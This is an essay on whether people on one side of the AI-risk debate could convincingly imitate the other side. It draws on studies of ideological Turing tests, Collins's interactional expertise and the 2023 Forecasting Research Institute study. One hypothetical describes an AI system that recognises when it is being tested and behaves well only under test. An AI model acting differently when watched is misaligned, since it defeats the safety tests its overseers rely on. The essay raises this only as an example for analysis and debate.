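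The pass mark was sometimes low as well. The researchers set it by rounding the average rating of genuine arguments to the nearest whole point on a seven-point scale. Non-vegans rated each other's arguments against veganism only 4.49 on average, so a vegan's imitation could pass with a 4, which meant "neither agree nor disagree". By this standard 71% of the vegans' imitations passed, but only 32% did when the researchers required agreement. In all six groups, imitations scored lower on average than genuine arguments, but never by more than three quarters of a point.

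Brand and colleagues propose the test as a measure of open-mindedness that does not depend on how people describe themselves. People who passed thought better of their opponents, but the link is weak in most of the data. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. That gap shrank to 58% against 56% when the researchers compared imitations with the genuine arguments instead of requiring outright agreement. The researchers also note that causation could run either way, since charitable people may try harder to find good reasons for the other side.

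The most direct test of what imitators think comes from *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, by David Gamba, Daniel Romero and Grant Schoenebeck. In the study, 203 students argued for or against proposals on divisive issues such as abortion, either in writing or in an anonymous live chat. Some defended their own side and others the opposite one. Panels of three judges picked the better argument and guessed who was pretending.

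Arguing for the other side moved students' own opinions towards it. The shift was about 0.9 standard deviations after writing and 0.5 to 0.6 after debating, and much of it remained some weeks later. The researchers had expected the most convincing students to move furthest, because they thought a convincing performance reflects deeper engagement with the arguments, but they found no sign of this. Immediately after the task, students whom the judges thought authentic had moved 0.21 points less than the others on the opinion scale, with an uncertainty range from 0.43 less to 0.01 more.

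This is only weak evidence that convincing the judges requires no understanding. Anna could understand optimism perfectly and stay a pessimist, so a change of opinion is a poor measure of understanding. The estimate also pools the imitators with students who argued for their own side.

### Vocabulary, arguments and new questions

Imitators can reproduce a view to different depths. The easiest part to reproduce is its *vocabulary*, meaning the favourite terms, the authors everyone cites and the tone. Reproducing its *arguments* takes more study, because imitators must give the reasons that holders give and connect them in the right order. *Extending* the view is hardest, because imitators must answer a question that no published text has settled in a way that holders would accept as following from what they believe.

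People who know a view second-hand often reveal this in the arguments they choose. Preposterous Universe's *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test* recalls Ilya Somin's admission that his imitation liberal sometimes seemed more interested in disputing libertarianism than in making a positive case. He knew how liberals reply to people like himself. Anna could easily write an optimist who spends the whole essay answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, though many real optimists seldom think about him.

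A question for the AI risk test should bring out all these differences, for example: *A company finds that its new AI system behaves well in every safety test, but that it can usually tell when someone is testing it. Should the company release it?*

An imitator who knows only the vocabulary might reply that "doomers" are hyping a "stochastic parrot", a critics' phrase for a system that strings words together without knowing what they mean. This sounds like some optimists but does not address the problem of the tests. An imitator who has learned the arguments might write that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, that the system therefore has no hidden motive, and that the company should go ahead. Optimists do make that argument, but the imitator has applied it mechanically.

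To extend the view to this case, the imitator has to work out what an optimist would care about in it. An optimist who, like Gary Marcus, believes that AI is already doing damage might well oppose the release. If the system can recognise a test, the company can learn little from its good behaviour about how it will treat customers, and someone can want tests that work without fearing extinction. An optimist closer to Pope might first ask whether the system behaves any differently when it cannot tell that it is being tested. Both could deny that noticing a test is evidence that the system is plotting. Anna would find this question particularly awkward because her own main worry is a system that behaves well only under test, and she might assume that an optimist has to dismiss that worry.

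The published tests varied in depth. Mastroianni's prompt could be answered with vocabulary and a few commonplaces, while Brand and colleagues asked for arguments. Brennan's entrants had to explain Gamergate, a bitter online dispute about feminism and video games, and say what would convince them they were wrong. Libresco went furthest from the standard arguments in 2013. As Patheos' *[Turing 2013] Atheist Round Entries Index* shows, she asked about polyamory, euthanasia and the literary genre that best matched the entrant's philosophy.

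But a question can be too remote from a view for the view to constrain the answer. Atheism doesn't imply a preference for any genre, so judges have to fall back on their idea of what atheists are like, and two Catholics can do better than every atheist in the round. The professor's answer about markets succeeded in 2015 for much the same reason. A useful question has to be new enough that imitators can't look up the answer and close enough to the view that its holders would agree that some answers are wrong. The question about the release only partly meets the second condition, since optimists would disagree about what the company should do. Judges would have to pay more attention to an entrant's reasons than to the verdict.

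### Block's machine and the value of follow-up questions

A convincing performance might come from something other than understanding, however good the questions are. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block made this point about the original Turing test by imagining a machine. Its programmers write and store every sensible conversation of a given length, say an hour. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would answer as sensibly as its programmers, but only by looking up what they wrote. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what the answers are.

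The same is true of a person. In principle, Anna could memorise an optimist's answer to every question a judge might ask without understanding any of the answers. So the premise that only understanding can produce a recognisable statement is false if it allows no exceptions.

In practice, nobody could convince the judges by reciting memorised answers if the judges are free to ask what they like. An essay on a known topic requires only one memorised answer, but in a conversation each question can depend on the previous answer. If a judge had 20 sensible follow-ups at every step, five steps would allow 3.2 million (20⁵) different conversations. Anna would need fewer answers than that, because many of the questions would overlap. But to tell reliably which differently worded questions call for the same answer and which don't, she would need to know what the answer means, and then she would no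 longer be merely reciting.

This reply turns the premise into a claim about probability. Block's machine is still possible, but when a person with an ordinary memory answers unexpected questions well for an hour, understanding is by far the most likely explanation. The reply doesn't support tests that use a fixed prompt, as most have so far. Libresco saw the limits of essays early. In Patheos' *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012), she wrote that she would love to try chat logs the following year, but her entrants still submitted written answers in 2013 and 2015.

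Mastroianni is less sure that conversation would expose imitators. He says people might not know what to ask, and everybody might start to look suspicious under questioning. The judges would therefore need to know the view well enough to ask about what imitators usually get wrong.

### Language models as imitators

Language models are much closer to Block's machine than any person is, because they have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. They can now write a persuasive case for either side of the AI risk dispute within seconds, in whatever style the user wants. Unlike Block's machine, they can also answer questions that nobody has asked before, so follow-up questions do not reliably trip them up as they would someone reciting a memorised script.

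People disagree about whether such a system understands what it writes. If it does not, then something without understanding can produce statements that a view's holders recognise, and the premise is false for machines in practice as well as in principle. If it does, the premise still stands, but a convincing text no longer shows whose understanding went into it. Either way, the argument has to be limited to people working without help, though it can still work for them. A mental arithmetic exam is still evidence about a pupil who doesn't have a calculator. The reasons for trusting Anna's performance are her limited memory and the effort of learning a view from outside, and these apply whatever machines can do.

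Language models are a serious problem for written tests taken at home. Brennan left entries open for a week, and in that time anyone could now use a model to produce an excellent imitation without having read a single optimist. The organiser would have little chance of proving it. Mastroianni's team collected their statements in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, but an online repeat today would partly measure how many participants had used a model. If real optimists also let a model tidy their prose, their texts lose the rambling anecdotes and odd emphases by which judges sometimes recognise sincerity, and imitations become harder to detect even when the imitator has worked alone.

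Organisers can't simply hand the judging to a machine either. When Mastroianni gave 48 of his statements to ChatGPT in May 2024, it was even more likely than the human readers to accept them as genuine. Newer models may do better, but if a model could spot imitations reliably, imitators could also use it to find and remove whatever gave them away.

A secure test would probably resemble the debates that Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck ran. Their students came to supervised sessions, prepared for 25 minutes and then argued through an anonymous chat, so the organisers could watch them but the judges did not know who they were. In Anna's test, she and the real optimists would have to work under the same conditions, and optimist judges would ask the questions live. Anna could still study beforehand by practising against a language model, but she would have to answer the judges' questions without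 it.

Organisers who can only run a written test could use a language model as the comparison imitator. If the judges believed its texts as often as Anna's, her pass would show only that she had done as well as a tool anyone can use.

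## Whether immersion gives the ability to pass

Anna has worked on AI risk for ten years and has spent most of that time on her own side's arguments, reading papers by pessimists and rehearsing replies with colleagues who agree with her. She has spent some time reading the other side's texts, such as the essays of Pinker and Pope. She has spent very little time with optimists themselves, so she has seldom heard what they say to each other, which of their own arguments they find weak, or how they answer when she pushes back. All of this counts as experience, but the judges will test her only on how optimists think, and ten years among pessimists may have taught her little about that.

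### A sociologist among physicists

The best evidence that immersion works comes from Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied the physicists searching for gravitational waves, the ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. He conducted 22 interviews with them in the 1970s. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and spent more time with them than with any other group, including other sociologists. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he found he could talk physics with them over lunch. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call this *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk fluently about a field without being able to practise it.

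Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that a group needs both talk and practice to develop its understanding of the world, but an individual can pick up that understanding from the talk alone. The strongest form of their hypothesis is that such a person could become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any language-only test. They call this a bold conjecture and admit that they did not really believe it when they set out to find where it failed.

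*An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) describes a test that Collins took himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist from the field answered. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was by Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

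The test was very small, with nine judges and one genuine entry. It was also made easier for Collins, because the organisers barred mathematical questions and edited out obvious signs of style, and nobody asked anything personal. *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book on expertise, objects that a mathematical problem would expose a sociologist at once. The reviewer asked an experimenter in the field, who confirmed that mathematics was central to his work. Anna would not need technical questions barred, since optimists have no technical skill that she lacks. The editing would matter more to her, because judges in the tests on religion and politics often relied on tone and choice of examples.

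In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins took a harder test. He and eight other people answered eight new questions, and markers scored each answer from one ("does not know") to four ("knows"), for a maximum total of 32.

| Who answered | Average score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average score from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
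| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three other physicists | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The social scientists who marked the answers could hardly tell anyone apart, which is a good reason to use judges who know the view from inside. The result for the three other physicists is the most relevant to Anna, who has read the optimists about as thoroughly as they had read about gravitational waves. They were astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department as the gravitational-wave group. The best of them told Collins that the answers came from seminars by people in the field, papers read for peer review and policy committees, and semi-popular articles. Even with this reading, a little contact with the field and careers in physics, they did barely better than two social scientists. So few people answering eight questions cannot settle much, and Collins was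 testing his own theory.

### What reading leaves out

An argument that Collins had in 2000 shows what spending time with specialists can add. Barry Barish directed LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Collins argued that the project needed more basic research on noise, the disturbances that can drown out a signal. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down to the required level, so the greater length would provide the rest of the sensitivity needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a set-up that the big detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish conceded that the change could bring in new noise, though only of a kind he thought boring.

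In a note on the transcript, Collins challenged readers who had followed the discussion to work out what he should say next. If they couldn't, he wrote, they had less expertise than he did, however well they felt they understood. Anna can test herself the same way. She may follow every step of an essay by Pope and still not know how he would reply to an objection he hasn't answered in print, and optimist judges who question her live will ask about such objections.

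Spending time with specialists also teaches people which texts to ignore. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking gravitational waves he claimed to have detected with bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like a potential Nobel prize. Collins asked around and found that only he had read it, because physicists had stopped trusting Weber years before. Collins and Evans make the same point about parents who believed that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Many had thought hard about it, but without contact with specialists they could not tell which papers the field had dismissed. Anna might likewise build her whole entry around a famous article that optimists find embarrassing.

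Much of the thinking in AI safety is never written down, so an optimist who wants to imitate a pessimist can't rely on a reading list. The interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) spoke to 17 experts because many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and shared offices. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain about the same problem from the optimists' side. They want to answer the people who say their work will destroy the world, but they find no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites the AI safety community.

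Knowledge gained through immersion also goes out of date. One question in the 2015 test asked what noise an underground detector would avoid. Collins thought mainly of shifts in gravity caused by wind and changing air density, and marked the physicists down for answering differently. He had missed that they had since decided tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. He was more troubled by no longer knowing many of the people involved. When physicists began discussing their first real detection by email in September 2015, he knew only about 20 of the 45 people writing, so he often could not tell how seriously to take a message. An imitator who learned the optimists' case in 2016 would have a similar problem. She might argue confidently that there are things machines will never manage, although optimists have since had to find better reasons for their view.

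Another reason Collins's success may not carry over to Anna is that he did not think gravitational-wave physics was a mistake. He writes that he came to like the physicists and their project, and they had no reason to keep him at a distance. Anna thinks the optimists are wrong about something that could kill everyone, and she has built a career on saying so. Collins showed that an outsider can come to understand a practice he never takes part in by spending time with the people who do. His experience leaves open whether this works as well for an opponent, who has a reason to notice every weak argument and forget the good ones.

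### Why minorities often imitate majorities better

Collins, Evans and two colleagues tested whether two groups could pass as people with an ability they lacked. Colour-blind people grow up hearing others mention colours all day, and according to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), questioners who talked with them about colour could not tell them from people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note by ear, seldom hear anyone discuss what it is like to have it, and judges with perfect pitch could tell that they lacked it.

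The researchers found a similar asymmetry with blindness. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes how a judge typed questions to two hidden people, one who belonged to the judge's own group and one who pretended to. Blind people imitated the sighted more successfully than sighted people imitated the blind. Collins and Evans attribute this to the fact that blind people spend their lives in conversation with the sighted, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone blind.

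Arsal and colleagues point out that the analysis treated every game as independent, although some participants had played several roles. The judges had also written their own questions, so some pretenders faced easier ones than others. In their own version, Arsal and colleagues had everyone answer the same question, about how they cross a street. They too concluded that people can acquire this kind of knowledge by immersing themselves in the group that has it.

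The journalist Matthew Reisz played the game in Cardiff and confidently mistook a woman for a man. In *The imitation game* (2017), he suggests that women who have to get by in "a man's world" need a good sense of how men behave. One wrong guess is weak evidence for this, and a lifetime spent around the other sex does not guarantee the ability to pass. Collins and Evans report that in a later, more refined version of the game, judges of either sex identified the pretender more often than chance.

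Applying this to AI risk requires knowing which side lives among the other. Many researchers would put the risk at 10% if asked, but few organise their lives around it as Anna does. Her relatives, her neighbours and most people who build software live as if extinction were no concern. By Collins and Evans's reasoning, she should be able to imitate them better than they could imitate her.

Sighted people talk constantly about what they see, but people who don't worry about AI rarely explain why they don't. Anna can learn from her neighbours how people talk when they find the subject far-fetched, but not why Pinker thinks that intelligence is not a single quantity. If the judges want the reasons of informed optimists, living among the unworried will help her much less than living among the sighted helps a blind person.

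The argument supports a firmer prediction about dissenters inside the AI safety community. Someone like Pope, who has learned the pessimists' language but rejects most of their conclusions, is like a member of a minority surrounded by people who hold the majority view. He should be able to pass as a pessimist more easily than most pessimists could pass as someone with his views.

### Partisans who follow politics closely

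Research on American politics suggests that immersion can also make people worse at describing their opponents. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), the psychologists Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt asked 2,212 Americans to answer a questionnaire about moral values, either as themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would, which let the researchers compare the imitated answers with the real ones.

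Participants correctly believed that liberals put more weight on compassion and fairness, and that conservatives put more on loyalty, authority and purity. But people on both sides exaggerated these differences, misjudging their own side's values as well as the other's. Liberals were the least accurate, which is some evidence against Krugman's boast.

The organisation More in Common studied the same tendency in *The Perception Gap* (2019), a survey of about 2,100 Americans just after the 2018 elections. Democrats and Republicans estimated what share of the other party held various opinions. On average, they thought about 55% of their opponents held views the researchers classed as extreme, but the actual share was about 30%. For example, Democrats guessed that around half of Republicans would agree that properly controlled immigration can be good for America, but more than four in five did.

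More engaged people were often less accurate. The most committed partisans on both sides made errors about three times as large as those of people who paid little attention to politics. People who followed the news most of the time made errors nearly three times as large as those of people who followed it only now and then. More education went with larger errors among Democrats but not Republicans. The researchers noted that highly educated Democrats also had fewer friends who disagreed with them.

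If following politics distorts people's picture of their opponents, ten years of following the AI risk dispute from one side might do the same to Anna's. But these are correlations, and a distorted picture could instead lead people to follow politics. Someone who believes that half the country is extreme has a good reason to keep watching the news. Strong convictions could also cause both the interest in politics and the unflattering guesses. Some partisans may give harsh estimates to express their feelings about the other party. To show that immersion is the cause, researchers would have to randomly assign people to follow more politics or spend time with opponents, then measure their accuracy.

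The opponents that engaged people meet are also unusual. A committed Democrat who argues online mostly meets committed Republicans, and may describe them accurately but be badly wrong about the average Republican voter, whom More in Common asked about. This would be a smaller handicap for Anna, because the optimists she has to imitate also argue about AI.

Estimating percentages is also a different skill from writing in someone's voice. In Mastroianni's study, partisans' false statements were as convincing as true ones, even though Americans have such distorted ideas of each other's opinions. A Democrat can wrongly think that most Republicans oppose all immigration and still write a believable paragraph in the voice of a Republican who worries about taxes. The research on partisans is therefore only moderate evidence that engagement would make Anna fail. It does suggest that she might fail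 by writing an optimist who is sure that nothing can go wrong, when many real optimists expect AI to do plenty of harm.

### What familiarity with AI risk arguments goes with

In the AI risk dispute, nobody has measured people's immersion in the other side's company, but two surveys have asked people how well they know the pessimists' ideas.

The least worried experts in Field's survey knew the fewest safety concepts, and he suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. One of the concepts was "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew it fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

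Most of the relationships were weak, however. Field compared familiarity with three concepts to agreement with five statements, and the strongest of the 15 correlations was −0.30, where 1 or −1 would mean that one answer perfectly predicts the other. A correlation of −0.30 means that familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's answers (0.30² = 0.09). Familiarity made almost no difference to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.09. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

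Field also gave respondents a short text to read, either a warning about advanced technology or, for comparison, a news article that did not mention extinction. Their opinions did not shift measurably. A few pages may be too little to persuade an expert, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read the arguments.

If Field's figures are typical, many optimists in machine learning would quickly fail as pessimists. Judges could expose them by asking about instrumental convergence, which most of his respondents had at best heard of. His survey doesn't show how well Anna would do as an optimist. He asked about machine-learning terms, and safety researchers knew the harder ones less well, but someone can understand the statistics without knowing why a colleague expects AI to stay under control. A fair comparison would also have to measure how well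 people know the optimists' arguments. Field's respondents gave a few, such as that language models have no motives of their own, or that warnings about AI extrapolate naively from graphs.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how people with different amounts of background reacted to the pessimists' case. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Both before and after the event, 89 people chose a range for the probability that AI development, if nobody interferes with it, leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

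| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which is only weak evidence that experts are an exception. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did (0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08). The gradual decline across the whole table is more convincing.

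This decline, like Anna's steady 30%, could reflect either insight or entrenchment. People who know the arguments well may already have taken them into account, or they may have stopped listening.

More surprisingly, familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event. If learning the arguments generally persuaded people, those who had heard most should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. But the audience was far from typical, since people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and at least half already put the risk at 40% or higher. Newcomers who were calm about AI probably did not attend. The audience may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers.

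The Harvard results suggest that an optimist could learn the outline of the pessimists' case quickly, since an hour of it changed many newcomers' minds. But nobody asked the audience to explain the argument afterwards, and people can accept a conclusion without being able to reconstruct the reasons for it. An optimist who had spent that hour with Soares might be able to repeat the vocabulary and the main arguments, but be unable to answer when a judge asked about something the talk did not cover.

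### Insider language

Robin Hanson's observation that outsiders seldom learn a small group's internal language is a reason to expect this. Outsiders often struggle with ordinary words that insiders use as shorthand for a whole argument, so "language" is a slightly misleading term.

One such shorthand is ice cream, which Pope discusses in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate foods rich in sugar, salt and fat, and people now satisfy the resulting tastes with ice cream, which did not exist when those tastes evolved. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that an AI trained towards one goal may end up wanting something else. An outsider who heard a pessimist mention ice cream would not recognise it as an argument, but Pope knows it well enough to reject it in detail. He replies that people like ice cream because eating it rewards them,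 so developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad behaviour. He also argues that evolution could not shape human values as directly as training can shape an AI's.

If Hanson is right, pessimists should usually pass more easily than optimists. An optimist has to learn the pessimists' vocabulary, while a pessimist like Anna can write the optimists' case in plain English. But after ten years she may no longer notice which of her words only pessimists use, and she could give herself away by using them.

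### Who keeps reading

The economist Philip Trammell explains differently why the people who know an argument best tend to accept it. In the blog post *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* (2019), he points out that people who find an argument implausible at first usually stop studying it. Those who study it for years are mostly people who found it plausible early on, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems.

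Suppose 1,000 people start reading a five-step argument, and at each step 70% of the remaining readers find it plausible and continue, while the other 30% give up. Only 240 people reach the fifth step, and 168 of them accept the conclusion (1,000 × 0.7⁵). That is 70% of those who read the whole argument, but only 17% of those who started. These figures would be the same whether or not the argument was sound. In a survey of these people, knowledge and belief would be correlated, much as they were in Field's.

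Some real readers give up out of boredom, and some change their minds years later, as Gowers did about the worth of his early objections. A sound argument may also lose fewer readers at each step than a bad one, in which case agreement among those who finish is still some evidence for it.

In the example, 300 of the 832 people who reject the conclusion stopped at the first step and another 210 at the second. They could imitate a believer only as far as they had read. Just 72, fewer than one in eleven, have read all five steps and remain unconvinced. Optimists who can pass as informed pessimists should therefore be rare, even if optimists are as able and fair-minded as anyone else.

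Anna has a different handicap, which is that she has never felt how convincing the optimists' objections are to someone who gives up because of them. She knows the objections, having met them at every step, but she is still in the field because none of them stopped her. She may state an objection correctly and still make it sound easy to overcome. A former pessimist who left the field would probably write it better.

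Trammell's argument also suggests a way to test whether optimists are calm because they have spent little time on the pessimists' case. The test would be to persuade people who had stopped reading to continue, and to spend many hours with the other side as they did. The Forecasting Research Institute arranged this in 2023.

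## The 2023 study in which optimists and pessimists summarised each other's arguments

The Forecasting Research Institute had already brought the two camps together once, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters" estimated the chances of various catastrophes and had an incentive to persuade each other. Superforecasters are generalists with outstanding records at predicting events, mostly political ones a year or two ahead. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with the median superforecaster's 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much.

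According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of existential risk. This slightly favours the optimists, but someone can predict a pessimist's estimate without knowing the reasons for it.

Some readers thought the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for worry. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. A participant, Damien Laird, wrote that discussion within the teams had declined over time. On the pessimists' side, another participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent progress in AI was hype, and that he was unprepared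 to explain why he disagreed with them.

The institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, partly to check whether such complaints explained the gap. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

### Eleven optimists and eleven pessimists

The researchers recruited eleven "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two specialists) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, suggested the first candidates.

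The skeptics were AI risk optimists and the concerned participants were pessimists, though these labels fit only roughly. Two of the pessimists began with estimates of 9% and 4%, and several optimists considered themselves worried, including one who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

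Over eight weeks, the optimists spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the pessimists 31. The optimists had more to read, including Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays about how AI could transform the world. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The pessimists had no comparable course in optimism, so the study is better evidence of what optimists can learn about pessimism than of what pessimists can learn about optimism, which is what matters for Anna.

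Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum, where moderators occasionally stepped in when an exchange became combative. The researchers gave everyone an alias.

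### What each side thought the other had argued

In a survey at the end, the researchers asked participants for the three best arguments each side had put forward. The researchers sorted the answers into lists, so readers can compare the arguments a group gave for its own position with those its opponents attributed to it. "Base rates" are how often similar things have happened in the past.

| The optimists' case, in their own account | The optimists' case, as pessimists summarised it |
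|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Several things, many of them unprecedented, would all have to go wrong |
| Killing everyone is hard | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people is not |
| Theory should not count for too much without real examples | The arguments are mostly theoretical and have little evidence behind them |
| People will probably solve the problems of alignment and control | People may stop dangerous AI, as they have controlled other technologies |
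| There is too little evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people | – |
| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | – |

| The pessimists' case, in their own account | The pessimists' case, as optimists summarised it |
|---|---|
| Survival requires many things to go right, and many of them seem unlikely | – |
| Base rates are hard to use for a transformative technology | Base rates are hard to use for unprecedented situations |
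| Progress is fast | Progress has been fast, often faster than people predicted |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
| Nobody knows how to solve alignment | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Short-term incentives may make AI companies incautious | Incentives may make AI developers less cautious |
| – | Powerful technology that people understand poorly is inherently risky |
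| (Much less common) | A disaster this bad calls for great caution even if it is unlikely |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that each side understood the other's views well. This seems right for most of the arguments. The pessimists knew that optimists distrust long chains of theory, and the optimists knew that pessimists distrust base rates.

But the pessimists' list of the optimists' arguments leaves out two: that AI may have no wish to harm us and that 2100 is too soon. The researchers later name both subjects, what AI systems will want and how long they will take to surpass people at everything, as key reasons for the long-term disagreement. Individual pessimists did touch on both. Zoe noted that killing everyone probably requires an AI that actively wants to, and Quentin thought the optimists' most interesting point was how long companies may take to build AI into the economy. The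 omissions may therefore come partly from how the researchers grouped the answers.

When summarising the pessimists' case, the optimists left out the first argument on the pessimists' own list, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study on the EA Forum. Teshi, a pessimist, had explained its importance on the project's forum. In the style Teshi called "default-success", optimists list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, so four steps at 30% each give a chance of extinction below 1% (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). In the "default-failure" style, pessimists list the things that must go right for humanity to survive, so four of those at 80% each give only a 41% chance of survival (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). An optimist who knows all the pessimists' other arguments but not this one might not see how they lead to an estimate of 25%.

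The omission may matter less than its place at the top of the list suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the argument with a single three-word survey answer. At least one optimist, Blake, had also heard the argument from a pessimist, who said in a call that very few of the ways things could go leave humans alive.

The optimists were also much more likely than the pessimists to name precaution as one of the best arguments for concern. One of them, Claire, wrote that since nobody knows what advanced AI will make possible, people should plan for the worst. This argument is useful to someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, because it justifies taking AI seriously without raising that estimate, but someone who puts the risk at 25% hardly needs it. In a blind test, an optimist who relied on it might sound like a worried optimist rather than a pessimist. However, the survey asked for the *best*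 arguments, so the optimists may have picked the ones they found most convincing themselves.

Some of the wording would probably have revealed the imitators too. Flint, an optimist, summarised the pessimists' case as a warning that AIs will almost certainly attain "super-sentience" before 2100. Most pessimists would say "superintelligence", because their argument concerns what an AI can do and doesn't require sentience, the capacity to feel. Blake matched the tone better, writing as an exasperated pessimist who complained of the optimists' "smug dismissiveness".

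### Participants who felt misunderstood

The researchers asked participants for their general opinion of the other group, but not whether that group had understood them. Seven of the eleven optimists were satisfied or very satisfied with the pessimists and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven pessimists were satisfied or very satisfied with the optimists and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants commented that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or got the facts wrong.

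A long exchange between Eve, an optimist, and Wesley, a pessimist, shows what such a complaint could look like. Eve posted an essay by Andrei Plakhov, who leads AI work at the Russian company Yandex, about a thought experiment in which an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible kills everyone for their resources. Plakhov argues that a real engineer would ask for a lot of paper clips within a fixed time and budget, and would build in diminishing rewards for extra ones. Such an AI might steal or evade taxes, but it would gain nothing by taking over the world. Machine learning engineers call such built-in restraint regularisation.

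Wesley replied that the essay argued against a view that worried machine learning researchers mostly don't hold. They expect an advanced AI to know perfectly well what people want, and "the problem isn't them knowing what we meant, it's them caring". Wesley linked to a mathematical paper and said it shows that AIs with limited goals can seek power too. Wesley also offered to discuss what seemed the essay's best point, the question of whether stealing and evading taxes differ in kind from seizing control of the world.

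Eve accused Wesley of "pattern-matching", meaning that he was answering a familiar argument instead of the one being made, and objected that the paper never mentions regularisation. Wesley answered that the paper's results cover AIs with exactly the limits Plakhov describes, whatever it calls them. Eve eventually took the blame for how heated the conversation had become.

After weeks of reading and discussion, Eve and Wesley each thought the other had missed the point. Yet in the survey, Eve listed among the pessimists' best arguments that instrumental convergence is "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions", and the researchers counted this as a match with the pessimists' own list. Eve had named the right topic, but Wesley would probably have said that Eve was wrong about what pessimists think about it. Rosenberg and colleagues allow for this, saying that there may be a level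 of understanding deeper than the ability to summarise, which perhaps takes longer to reach.

### Why the estimates hardly moved

The optimists' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the pessimists' fell from 25% to 20%. Expressed as odds, the pessimists' median fell from about 333 times the optimists' to about 208 times.

Six pessimists lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three gave reasons that had little to do with the optimists. They now thought regulation or a slowdown more likely, because GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because many leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the danger. A fourth had looked again at how often *Homo sapiens* drove other human species extinct and found the record less bleak than expected. Only one, who went from 65%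 to 55%, explicitly credited the project's discussions, which had suggested more ways AI might take over without killing everyone. The sixth gave no reason.

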